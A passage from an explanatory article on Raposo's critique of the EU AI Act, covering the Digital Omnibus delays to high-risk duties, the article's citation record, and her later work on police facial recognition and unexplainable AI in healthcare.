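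The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, estimated that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the Commission's cost study, objected that the think tank had misused their figures. Their estimate of about 17% in extra costs applied only to high-risk systems from companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements. All these figures are forecasts based on a draft that legislators later changed.

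Raposo's claim about the GDPR has better evidence. In a 2022 working paper, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. This supports Raposo's view that a European rights law can reduce innovation, but it does not measure what users gained in privacy. It is also a poor basis for predicting the effect of the AI Act, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to a minority of systems, while the GDPR affects almost any app that handles personal data.

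Nobody can measure how the high-risk requirements affect investment, because they do not apply yet. A company might already be avoiding Europe in anticipation of them, but it would be hard to separate that motive from others, such as the greater supply of venture capital in the United States.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. It addresses Raposo's objections about overlap and innovation but does little about self-assessment or redress.

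Its main effect is delay:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox available to each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected", but they give a narrower reason than Raposo did. They blame delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations, which left companies without the help they needed to comply. They do not conclude that the requirements themselves were excessive.

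They did lighten some duties. All small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises can now use a simplified quality management system, an option previously reserved for the smallest companies. Small mid-caps can use simplified technical documentation. Companies must still support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The EU's AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, may set up its own sandbox with priority access for smaller companies. Raposo wanted more support, but companies may have to wait another year for national sandboxes, the measure she considered most promising.

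Postponing the duties also exempts more systems from them. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never undergone a conformity assessment, if the provider first sold it in November 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

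The Omnibus made the law stricter in one area by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

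## How the article has been cited and what Raposo wrote next

By 31 March 2026, Crossref, a registry where publishers record details of academic works, had counted 22 works citing "Ex machina". That is five or six a year since the article appeared in March 2022, which is modest for an article about such a widely discussed law.

### What the count includes

Crossref counts citations from the reference lists that publishers deposit with each new work. It counts a citation only if the citing work's publisher deposits the reference and Crossref can match it to the right article.

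Crossref misses some citations. Its record for Raposo's own article lists no references, so the article doesn't add to the Crossref citation counts of the works it cites. The same may be true of articles in other law journals that cite in footnotes. A legal footnote can combine several citations with comments on them, and someone has to separate these before the publisher can deposit a usable list. Blog posts, court judgments and official reports often have no Crossref record, though lawyers use all three to discuss new legislation. The number of works citing "Ex machina" is therefore probably higher than 22.

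Citation indexes count differently, so their totals are not comparable. Google Scholar searches the web for academic writing, including theses and working papers, and usually gives higher totals, some of them inflated by duplicates. Scopus and Web of Science cover selected publications, so they can miss a citation in a small national law journal.

"Ex machina" is not among the most cited early assessments of the draft Act. Scholars have cited Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's article, published in the summer of 2021, far more often. It came out a little over half a year before Raposo's, which can explain only a small part of the difference.

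The total also counts a passing mention the same as a detailed discussion, and it includes self-citations. Raposo cites "Ex machina" in a 2025 book chapter, and probably in a June 2022 article on facial recognition, so she may account for two of the 22 citations. No scholar appears to have published a detailed reply to the article.

### The facial recognition law she wanted

Raposo's 2021 blog post left open whether she wanted a wider ban on facial recognition. She answered that question in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Law Enforcement in Europe* (2022), which proposes what a law on police use of the technology to identify people should contain. She aimed to allow this use under certain conditions, protecting the people involved while giving police the tools to combat serious crime.

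In this article, Raposo views the draft Act much as she does elsewhere. She suggests that it may be too cautious about AI in general and facial recognition in particular, but also finds its limits on live identification "not that restrictive" in practice. Because the draft does not mention other police uses, she reads it as allowing them, subject to the rules for high-risk or low-risk systems. Those rules mostly applied to the companies that made and imported the software, and did not specify when the police could use it or against whom. She cites her own publications from 2021 and 2022 for some of these points, and "Ex machina" is probably one of them.

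She had a practical reason for wanting more detail. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition was proportionate but still unlawful, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. A police force can therefore lose in court for lack of clear rules, even if it uses the technology proportionately.

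Raposo would have preferred national laws to a single EU law, since criminal justice and national security are largely matters for the member states. The draft might have made this difficult, because it limited member states' power to add their own restrictions. The final Act removes the doubt by letting member states pass stricter laws on live and delayed biometric identification.

Under the EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, police and prosecutors may process biometric data only where "strictly necessary". Raposo argues that this cannot mean the police must avoid facial recognition whenever another method exists, because there almost always is one, even if it is slower or less accurate. For instance, officers could search recorded footage for a face by watching all of it themselves. She would allow the technology only if less intrusive methods could not reasonably achieve the same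 aim. This test is workable, but its results depend largely on how much delay the police can reasonably be expected to accept.

The seriousness of the crime also matters. Raposo draws on the British data protection regulator, which judged the technology's effectiveness by its benefit to society rather than by the number of arrests. On this view, finding an abducted child is a real benefit, but catching pickpockets and shoplifters is not.

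Raposo would limit facial recognition to particularly grave crimes, meaning those that severely threaten national security, public health, or groups in need of protection, such as children and ethnic minorities. She objects to the draft listing corruption and fraud because they do not affect anyone's life or physical integrity.

Her own proposal does not solve this problem. She suggests defining serious crime with existing EU lists, including the one she has just criticised. The other two are in Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the regulation on Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and both also include corruption. Her public health example is also debatable. She would let the police use facial recognition to find people who break an isolation order after a positive COVID-19 test, if national law makes that a crime, but many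 people would consider large-scale corruption more serious.

Raposo argues that the police should use facial recognition only on "persons of interest", meaning people they particularly suspect, unless an investigation requires a wider search and the authorities justify it. This would work well for recorded images, where an officer can select one face and compare it with a database. It is harder to apply to a live camera in a town square, which has to scan everyone who passes to find one suspect. There, the rule can realistically limit only whom the police look for. The final Act takes this approach, but passers-by are still scanned.

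Raposo wanted the law to restrict facial recognition to criminal investigations and expressly prohibit especially objectionable uses, such as using it solely to determine characteristics with a history of discrimination, including gender, ethnic origin, skin colour and sexual orientation. The final Act prohibits AI that uses biometric data to infer race or sexual orientation, among other things, but not gender. It also makes an exception for law enforcement, the area she was writing about, so it is weaker than her proposal there.

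She also opposes indiscriminate mass surveillance, in which everyone is watched without any reason for suspicion. She gives China's treatment of the Uighurs as an example, but notes that it can happen in democracies too, since police in the United States have sometimes used facial recognition in Black neighbourhoods. She objects partly because ordinary behaviour, such as wearing large sunglasses or looking at the ground, can start to seem suspicious.

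A facial recognition search needs a picture of the person and, usually, a database to compare it with. Raposo wanted the law to specify which pictures the police could use, especially from social media. Her main example was Clearview AI, a company that built a huge database of faces from photographs it collected on the internet and sold access to police forces. In 2021 the French data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting photographs and delete those it held.

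The final Act's ban on indiscriminate scraping resolves only part of her question, because it does not cover an officer who copies one photograph from a suspect's public profile. Whether the officer may use that photograph still depends mainly on data protection law and national rules on criminal investigations.

Raposo's proposal shows that she did not oppose detailed regulation in general. She criticised the EU for burdening developers with too many rules, but she wanted more rules on police use of facial recognition than the draft contained. The two positions are compatible because her proposed law would mainly have bound the police, not companies.

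### Unexplained decisions in healthcare

Raposo later returned to health law with two articles on AI systems whose decisions are hard to explain. In the first, *How is 'Unexplainable' and Non-transparent AI Affecting Healthcare Delivery?* (2024), she argues that a lack of transparency and explainability makes AI less effective in healthcare and slows its adoption. The problems she lists include bias, wrong results, unclear accountability, medical decisions without a justification, and a loss of trust.

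Because experts disagree about what "transparency" and "explainability" mean, she treats them as separate concepts. Transparency means disclosing information about a system, such as its purpose and training data. Explainability, as the word is commonly used, concerns why the system produced a particular result. Even if a company published a full description of the data used to train its tumour-detection software, a doctor might still not know why the software flagged one patient's scan and not another's.

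The distinction matters for the AI Act because a duty to disclose information does not necessarily give patients an explanation. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it properly. The Act's right to an explanation usually does not cover medical devices, so a patient may have to rely on what the doctor can find out.

In *The fifty shades of black*, published in the *Medical Law Review*, Raposo (2025) examines the same problem under the name "black box medicine". She writes that AI can improve diagnosis and help doctors tailor treatment to the patient, but that the lack of explanations worries patients, doctors and developers. Demand for explainable AI has grown as the systems have become more complex.

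### The 2025 book on the final Act

In October 2025 Springer published Raposo's *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, an edited volume of about 589 pages on the law as adopted. Its contributors cover prohibited practices, high-risk systems, conformity assessments and the role of national authorities. They also examine how the Act interacts with the GDPR and the Medical Devices Regulation, the two laws Raposo had used to illustrate overlap. Other chapters compare the EU's approach with those of non-EU countries.

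Raposo wrote the closing chapter, "Reflections on the AI Act: Brussels, Do We Have a Problem?", and cites "Ex machina" in it. The citation alone does not show whether the final Act changed her mind, since she could be citing the article to repeat, revise or withdraw its objections.

The book appeared a month before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, so it predates the postponement of the high-risk duties and the new measures to reduce overlap with product law. Both changes affect objections Raposo raised in 2021 and 2022.
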